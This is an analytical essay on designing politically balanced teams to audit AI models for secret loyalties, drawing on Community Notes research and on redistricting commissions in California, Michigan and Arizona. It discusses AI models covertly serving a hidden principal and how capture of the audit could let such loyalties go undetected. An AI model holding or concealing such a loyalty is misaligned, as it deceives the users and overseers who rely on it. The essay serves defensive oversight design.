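| Ratings from Brandt's camp (factor 1) | 98 helpful | 50 helpful |
| Ratings from Ames's camp (factor −1) | 2 not helpful | 40 helpful, 10 somewhat helpful |
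| Average rating | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Note term | 0 | 0.45 |
| Note factor | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Result | Withheld | Published |

For the first accusation, the formula has to predict 1 for Brandt's camp and 0 for Ames's, so 0.5 + note term + note factor = 1 and 0.5 + note term − note factor = 0. The note term is therefore 0 and the note factor is 0.5. Ames's camp gives the second accusation an average of 0.9, and replacing 0 with 0.9 in the second equation gives a note term of 0.45 and a note factor of 0.05. The first accusation would win a simple vote, since 98% of raters found it helpful, but the formula ranks the second higher because both camps accept it.

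An audit team could use the method to discover which factions really oppose each other, but it can misclassify newcomers. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) explains that the formula treats new raters as politically neutral until they have rated enough notes. If Ames's friends registered a new party, the formula would at first treat it as neutral.

A single factor also allows for only one kind of disagreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic formula to 212.9 million ratings and found two kinds. The first was the divide between left and right. The second was largely independent of the first, and they interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of the least divisive on the second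 factor and 11.7% of the most divisive. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been worse.

The small regional party that suspects the mining company may sit in the middle of a left-right scale, next to moderates who have never thought about the company. An audit team that used the scale to choose opponents would have no reason to pick that party.

Small groups also struggle to attract enough raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X publishes 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% worldwide. When they compared notes with similar numbers of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so the low rate was due to a shortage of raters, not the formula.

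### Accuracy, delay and manipulation on X

Earlier studies that Truong and colleagues cite found volunteers about as accurate as professional fact-checkers. But in one study they cite, X never showed the note on 74% of the misleading posts that had an accurate one. Up to January 2025, X had published 8.3% of all notes, after an average delay of 26 hours, by which time many posts had already spread. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a note cuts reposts by about half if it appears within 12 hours, but by less than 10% if it appears after about 48 hours.

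Truong and colleagues fed invented ratings into X's published software, so they knew which notes were truly helpful and could measure the software's errors precisely. When every rater rated every note, the software held back 1.3% of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it held back more than 40% in every condition they tested.

They also simulated raters who deliberately marked down notes they found helpful. X's software filters out people whose ratings often conflict with the final outcomes, and this worked while such raters were few. Once they made up about 12% of all raters and did this consistently, they could shift the outcomes, so the filter stopped catching them. No helpful note then got through, even though the raters had not coordinated. The real system may be harder to manipulate because, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), X also looks for groups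 of accounts that rate together and collects extra ratings before it settles a note's status.

Publication can undo an agreement. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of the notes X displayed later lost their helpful status and disappeared. After a note appeared, people with views similar to its author's gave it more support, and people with opposing views gave it more negative ratings. The negative ratings explained a substantial part of the disappearances. Auditors from Ames's party might likewise sign a finding in private and disown it after newspapers report it.

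X's rules may also have led the minority to keep quiet. In September 2022 the company made the right to write notes depend partly on how often a volunteer's ratings matched the eventual outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that the minority's views moved towards the centre. Controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes. The researchers conclude that people in the minority began siding with the majority to protect their privileges. That is plausible, but Musk bought the company in October 2022, so other changes may have contributed. An audit team would create the same incentive if it invited back only auditors who had agreed with its earlier findings.

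There is some evidence that readers trust the system. In a study cited by Alimohammadi and colleagues, people found notes with broad support more trustworthy than the platform's warning labels. But in another study, cited by Truong and colleagues, people considered lay volunteers less legitimate than experts. Neither finding isolates the effect of political balance, because the notes also differed from the alternatives in who wrote them and how much they explained.

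### An experiment with rival auditors

None of these experiments had rival factions look for a secret loyalty. A direct test would give many teams the same access to the same set of models, some with a secret loyalty and some without. The set must include models without one because otherwise a team that accused every model would get a perfect score. Some teams would have members from one party, some from several rival parties and some from no party. The researchers could then show the teams' reports to voters of each party and ask whether they believed the findings.

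Such a test would be expensive. Suppose ordinary teams find the loyalty in 35% of audits and mixed teams in 50%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 170 teams of each kind to detect that difference reliably, and Marks and colleagues had four in total. AI agents could make up enough teams, but an agent told to act for Brandt's party loses nothing if Ames stays in power. A cheaper experiment could leave out the parties and give some auditors a list of suspects, with the true principal missing from half of the lists. That would at least measure how much a correct suspicion helps an audit and how much a wrong one hinders it.

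## How a rule-writer can capture the team, and procedures meant to prevent it

Suppose Ames's government writes the inclusion rule for an audit team and wants a friendly one. It has at least seven ways to get it, most of which have already come up:

- It can choose the test that favours it, as her coalition would choose the D'Hondt method in the six-party parliament.
- It can keep the test and move the threshold or the date. A 12% threshold removed party D, for example, and a government can appoint the team just before an election it expects to lose.
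- It can pick a compliant member of the rival party, as Republicans said Nancy Pelosi had done for the January 6 committee.
- It can create new factions or split old ones. Venezuela's supreme court gave opposition parties new leaders and let them keep the old names.
- It can label a rival extremist or foreign. Hong Kong's rule that only "patriots" may stand works this way.
- It can deny a rival's auditor a security clearance. The Bundestag majority of the 1980s did something similar when it cited secrecy to keep the Greens away from the intelligence budget.
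- It can remove members or suspend the whole body, as Trump did when he fired the Democrats on the FTC.

Most of these have honest uses, so the rule-writer can nearly always give a respectable reason, which makes capture hard to prove. Blocking one route may also just lead the rule-writer to use another. If Brandt's party may nominate its own auditor, as parties do for New York's election boards, Ames can't pick a compliant one, but her security service can still declare the nominee a security risk.

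### How California picks its map-drawers

Redistricting commissions are probably the most thorough attempt to close several of these routes at once. A legislature that draws its own districts can protect its members, and rival parties don't necessarily stop each other. *Adventures in Redistricting* (2012) describes California's 2001 map as a bipartisan gerrymander that put protecting incumbents first. Voters gave a citizens' commission the job of drawing state legislative districts in 2008 and congressional districts in 2010.

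More than 36,000 people applied to join the first commission. The law barred almost anyone with political experience, including anyone who had given a candidate more than $2,000 in a year. Three state auditors (a Democrat, a Republican and one from neither party) interviewed applicants in public and picked the 60 they considered most qualified, with 20 Democrats, 20 Republicans and 20 people who belonged to neither party.

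The four party leaders in the legislature then saw the list. Each leader may remove up to two applicants from each group, so the four can remove up to 24 in all, the California State Auditor explains. In 2010 they removed the full 24, leaving 36 names, according to the State of California's *Citizens Redistricting Commission (CRC)*. From these, the State Auditor drew three Democrats, three Republicans and two others by lot. Those eight then chose two more people from each group of remaining names, for a final split of five Democrats, five Republicans and four others. A map needs nine votes, including at least three from each group.

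Under this procedure, party leaders can keep people off the commission but can't put anyone on it. Suppose Democrats get a secret ally among the 20 Republicans. The Republican leaders have four strikes in that group, so they can remove him if they notice him. If they don't, and 12 Republicans are left when the State Auditor draws three, he has a 25% chance of being picked. Even if he gets a seat, Democrats need two more Republican votes to pass a map, whereas on the FEC one vote from outside a party can be enough.

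Strikes can also make the pool less diverse. The USC Schwarzenegger Institute's *Redistricting Commission Diversity Report* found that the auditors' screening made the pool more diverse, but the leaders' strikes then noticeably reduced the number of Latino applicants before the draw.

Michigan's redistricting commission, which voters created in 2018, relies more on chance than California's. The secretary of state invites at least 10,000 random voters to apply, and anyone else may apply too. A lottery weighted to resemble the state's population picks 200 applicants, 60 from each major party and 80 from neither. The four legislative leaders may strike five each, which is at most 10% of the pool, compared with 40% in California. A second lottery then picks all 13 members, four from each party and five from neither. No panel decides who is best qualified. This leaves fewer opportunities to rig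 the selection, but it also means nobody checks whether the members can do the work.

### Front groups in California

In December 2011, ProPublica's *How Democrats Fooled California's Redistricting Commission* described how Democrats had influenced the first commission from outside. The commission wanted to base districts on testimony from local communities, so Democratic members of Congress organised testimony that suited them.

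One group, OneSanJoaquin, called itself a non-profit, but ProPublica found no state where it had registered as one. Its Facebook page urged residents to download ready-made testimony and maps drawn by Paul Mitchell, a consultant to the Democratic congressman Jerry McNerney. More than a dozen people passed the testimony on to the commission, which accepted it without question. McNerney had won by one point in 2010, and according to his party's analysis, he would have won by seven in his new district.

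The commissioners had made themselves easier to fool by refusing to look at party data. The law only told them not to draw districts for partisan reasons, and one of their mapping consultants objected to the refusal. They also had no good way to organise the roughly 30,000 pieces of testimony they received, so they welcomed a finished map. "Other people offered testimony; we offered solutions," said the president of a business group whose map the commission adopted for the San Fernando Valley.

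Zoe Lofgren, who led California's Democrats in the House, replied that members of Congress had the same right to comment as other citizens and no control over the result. Commissioner Stanley Forbes said that some witnesses were bound to be "political shills" and that the commission had done its best to spot them. California Common Cause, which had campaigned for the commission, pointed out that the new map had displaced incumbents of both parties and put two Democratic congressmen, Howard Berman and Brad Sherman, in the same district. A Los Angeles Times editorial (2011) found "scant evidence" that the Democrats' tactics had made the process illegitimate.

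ProPublica has strong evidence of deception, including internal emails and the identity of the maps' true author. Its evidence that the deception changed the overall result is weaker. An internal party projection had Democrats gaining six or seven seats, but they gained four in 2012, and they might have gained some of those under any map that stopped protecting incumbents.

An audit team could make the same mistake as the commissioners if, to stay neutral, it refused to look at which party a model's answers helped. It would then be unlikely to find any loyalty the model had to that party.

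### Arizona's independent chair

Arizona's commission has five members. Legislative leaders choose two Republicans and two Democrats from a list of nominees, and those four choose a chair from outside both parties. In early 2011 they unanimously chose Colleen Mathis, an independent. She then voted with the Democrats to hire a mapping firm and to approve draft maps, and both votes passed three to two. The firm had worked for Barack Obama's presidential campaign, and many Republicans concluded that Mathis was not really an independent.

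On 26 October the Republican governor, Jan Brewer, accused all five commissioners of misconduct and gave them five days to respond. On 1 November the acting governor called the state Senate into a special session at 4:45 p.m. and asked it to remove Mathis. Removal required two thirds of the senators, and Republicans held 21 of the 30 seats, one more than they needed. The session was over by 6:35. Brewer had also wanted to remove the two Democrats but couldn't get enough votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Jan Brewer, Arizona panel battle over redistricting* (2011).

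The state's supreme court reinstated Mathis on 17 November. In *Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission v. Brewer* (2012), the judges explained that they had asked only whether the governor's stated reasons could amount to "substantial neglect of duty" or "gross misconduct", the state constitution's grounds for removal. They had not weighed the evidence about Mathis's conduct. Brewer complained that Mathis had failed to do business in public, but never alleged that a quorum had met in private, which is what the constitution forbids. Brewer also complained that the maps didn't meet the constitution's goals, but they were still drafts.

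Mathis was back within 16 days because the constitution limited the grounds for removal and a court enforced those limits. But Arizona's structure had encouraged the removal, because the body has two members from each party and one independent, and removing the independent leaves it deadlocked. Removing one of California's four independents would achieve less.

### Proposition 50

In 2025 California's Democrats overrode the commission's map without changing the commission's members. Texas Republicans had redrawn their state's congressional districts at Trump's urging, and Governor Gavin Newsom proposed to respond with a map that favoured Democrats. Texas Public Radio's *California voters OK new congressional lines, boosting Democrats ahead of midterms* (2025) explains that he needed a referendum because voters had given the commission its power over congressional districts. Voters easily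 approved the measure, Proposition 50, that November. The new map applies to the 2026, 2028 and 2030 elections, and then the commission regains its power. Paul Mitchell, who had drawn OneSanJoaquin's maps 14 years earlier, designed the new map.

Supporters had a reasonable case. If only one side obeys neutral rules, the other may win the House by breaking them. Newsom also put the measure to voters, while Republicans in Texas, Missouri and North Carolina acted through their legislatures. Opponents worried about the precedent, which Mike Madrid, an anti-Trump Republican, called "very, very dangerous" (Miller and Lathan, 2026, *Democrats’ blue wave beat Texas’ GOP gerrymanders*).

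Democrats may have gained little by suspending the commission's map. At least five of California's nine House Republicans lost their seats in November 2026, but Miller and Lathan say it isn't clear whether they would also have lost in the old districts, because the year was so good for Democrats. In the Los Angeles Times' *California Democrats crush GOP opponents in first test of new district maps* (2026), Mitchell, a Democrat, disputes that his party would have won all five seats anyway.

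Strikes and lotteries couldn't help here, because they protect a body's membership and the Democrats had targeted its powers. Their excuse also came from outside the state, and an excuse for weakening an AI audit might similarly come from abroad. Ames could say that it's too dangerous for her country to audit its own models while a hostile country leaves its models unexamined.

### Rules written before anyone knows whom they favour

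A rule-writer who can't tell whom a rule will help has less reason to slant it. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) examines ways to create this uncertainty. A rule can apply only to future events, use general terms instead of naming its targets, be hard to repeal, or take effect after a delay. For example, the US Constitution delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election, so members who vote for a rise may no longer be in office to receive it. A lottery also creates uncertainty, but Vermeule notes that constitutional law rarely uses one.

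An audit law could give a seat to every party that won at least 5% at the most recent election, but take effect only after two more elections. Ames wouldn't know whether she would be in government or opposition by then, so she would have less reason to insist on a method that favours the government.

Vermeule sees several weaknesses. Politicians who care mostly about the near future will choose whatever helps them now, even if the rule may hurt them in ten years. Later officials can also interpret a rule to suit themselves, and its writers can foresee this. Ignorance can also lead to worse decisions, because the information that lets people favour themselves may also help them decide well. This problem could be serious in AI, since a rule written eight years before its first use might not fit the models it covers.

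Ames can't know who will govern in eight years, but she can be fairly sure that party A will still be larger than party F. Delay would therefore protect Brandt much better than it would protect party F, and the two largest parties could still agree to split all the seats between them.

Vermeule contrasts such rules with rules against conflicts of interest, which keep people from benefiting from their own decisions. In 1791, at Robespierre's suggestion, France's Constituent Assembly barred its members from the first legislature under the constitution they were writing. The legislators who write an inclusion rule could likewise give up any right to serve on the first audit team or appoint its members. This would prevent personal favours, but the legislators could still write the rule to favour their parties.

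### Rules that survive a vote

A fair inclusion rule won't help for long if the next majority can repeal it. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) study constitutions with one voting rule for ordinary business and possibly another for amendments. They call a constitution self-stable if a society voting under its rules would choose not to change it, and argue that only such constitutions last.

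The same test works for an inclusion rule. Suppose the six-party parliament has 100 members and gives one audit seat to each party with at least 5%. The team then has five members, most of them from the opposition. Parties A and C, which govern together, would prefer the D'Hondt method. A and B would also like the rule that seats only the two largest parties. C, D and E would lose their seats under that rule, but F has no seat either way, so A and B might offer it a favour in return for its three votes. The table shows what happens if a change needs 51, 67 or 70 votes.

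| Proposed change | Votes in favour | If 51 needed | If 67 needed | If 70 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt, backed by A and C | 54 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Two-party rule, backed by A and B | 65 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Two-party rule, backed by A, B and F | 68 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The 5% rule is self-stable against these proposals if changing it requires at least 69 votes. A two-thirds requirement is not enough if F's votes can be bought.

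An unfair rule can be self-stable too. If the parliament had started with the two-party rule and required 70 votes to change it, party A could have blocked any change with its own 38 votes. Self-stability also depends on what people want at the time. California's commission had been popular for years and still was in 2025, but most voters wanted a Democratic map more. Requiring majorities of both Democratic and Republican voters would almost certainly have stopped Proposition 50, since polls showed more than 90% of Republicans against it. But that requirement would also let either party protect a commission that had stopped working.

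### Choosing auditors by strikes and lot

Suppose Congress copied California's procedure to choose a team that examines the AI models government offices use. The first difficulty would be screening, because few people can search a model's weights and training data for a hidden loyalty. Imagine 400 people in the country can do it, but 300 of them work for a developer or own shares in one, and half of the rest don't want the job. That leaves 50, who might include 30 Democrats, 8 Republicans and 12 others. California's rules give party leaders a total of eight strikes in each group, so they could remove every Republican.

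Fewer strikes would solve that problem, but Brandt's leaders would still strike the members of her own party who seemed closest to Ames, and Ames's leaders would strike the most determined and capable of Brandt's engineers. Losing both groups may be fine for drawing districts, where moderate members are more likely to agree on a map, but an audit team needs the determined engineers. The lottery stops Ames from choosing a compliant member of Brandt's party, but it also stops Brandt from sending her best engineer.

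The team could instead draw ordinary citizens by lot and hire experts to advise them, as redistricting commissions do. Much of the power would then shift to the experts. Republicans distrusted Mathis partly because of the choice of a mapping firm. In Michigan, a federal court threw out 13 Detroit-area legislative districts in 2023 because the commission had relied too heavily on race, largely on its experts' advice. A better compromise might let each party nominate ten engineers, let the other party strike two of them, and draw the auditors from the eight left on each list. Brandt's party could then nominate only good engineers, and Ames couldn't remove them all.

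Secrecy is a harder problem, because an audit team can't publish a model's weights, whereas Californians could watch the commission's meetings online and outsiders could compare its maps with the testimony. If the model is used for defence, its auditors will probably also need security clearances. The executive branch grants these in the United States, and courts have been very reluctant to review refusals since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). By refusing clearances, President Ames's officials could in effect strike any number of nominees, on top of the strikes her party's leaders get. The law could let Brandt's party replace any nominee who is refused clearance with another of its choice, and give an independent judge the final say after a second refusal.

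The hardest problem may be that auditors must get training data and code from the company they are investigating, whereas the map-drawers had census data that no party owned. Even a balanced team can receive incomplete records or the wrong version of the model. Like the overworked commissioners in California, auditors short of time would welcome ready-made summaries and tools from people with an interest in the result. Careful selection of auditors can't fix this, so the team would need a legal right to the records, and government offices should stop using a model if its developer won't hand them over.

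Selection is also slow. For California's 2020 commission, applications opened in June 2019 and the first eight names were due by July 2020, according to the California State Auditor's *2020 Citizens Redistricting Commission Application & Selection Process*. Developers release several models in that time. Congress could approve a pool of auditors in advance and draw a few for each audit shortly before it starts, which would also leave less time to bribe or threaten the auditors chosen.

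### A right to name principals

Any team small enough to keep secrets will leave some factions out. One remedy would be to let groups without a seat name principals that the auditors must test for. None of the audit proposals described so far includes this. The regional party that suspects the mining company would then no longer depend on the larger parties' goodwill.

Any group that collects a modest number of signatures could name one principal per audit. The auditors would have to search the training data and code for that name, and swap it for comparable names in a set number of requests. The group could write some of the requests, since it may know which subjects matter. It would get the results of those tests but no access to the weights. If the model has a public interface, the group could repeat the tests on its own. If the auditors skipped a test, the group could ask a court to order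 it, and a judge could more easily decide whether a test took place than whether a team is balanced.

The groups should submit names in confidence to an official whom neither the government nor the developer appoints. Otherwise a principal could learn of the suspicion and have the evidence removed, or a rival could put an innocent person in the headlines by naming him. The official could mix in some randomly chosen names so that neither the developer nor the auditors know which names the groups submitted.

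The team couldn't test every name. If each test takes an engineer two days and the team sets aside 60 days of engineer time, it can test 30 names. The official could merge duplicates and draw lots if too many remained. Friends of the principal might fill the list with useless names, and the signature requirement would only partly prevent this.

Testing many names also produces false alarms. If each innocent name has a 5% chance of looking suspicious by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm among 30 innocent names is 79%. A stricter standard that cuts the chance to 0.1% per name would reduce this to 3% but miss more of the subtle loyalties. It would be better to use the looser standard first, then use new requests to retest any name that looks suspicious.

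A clean result would mean only that these tests hadn't found a loyalty to that principal. The report should list the tests and the access level for each principal, and never say the model has been cleared.

Ames's government could still try to limit which groups may name a principal. But it would have a weaker excuse for that than for refusing a group a seat, because a group that only submits a name can't leak the weights.
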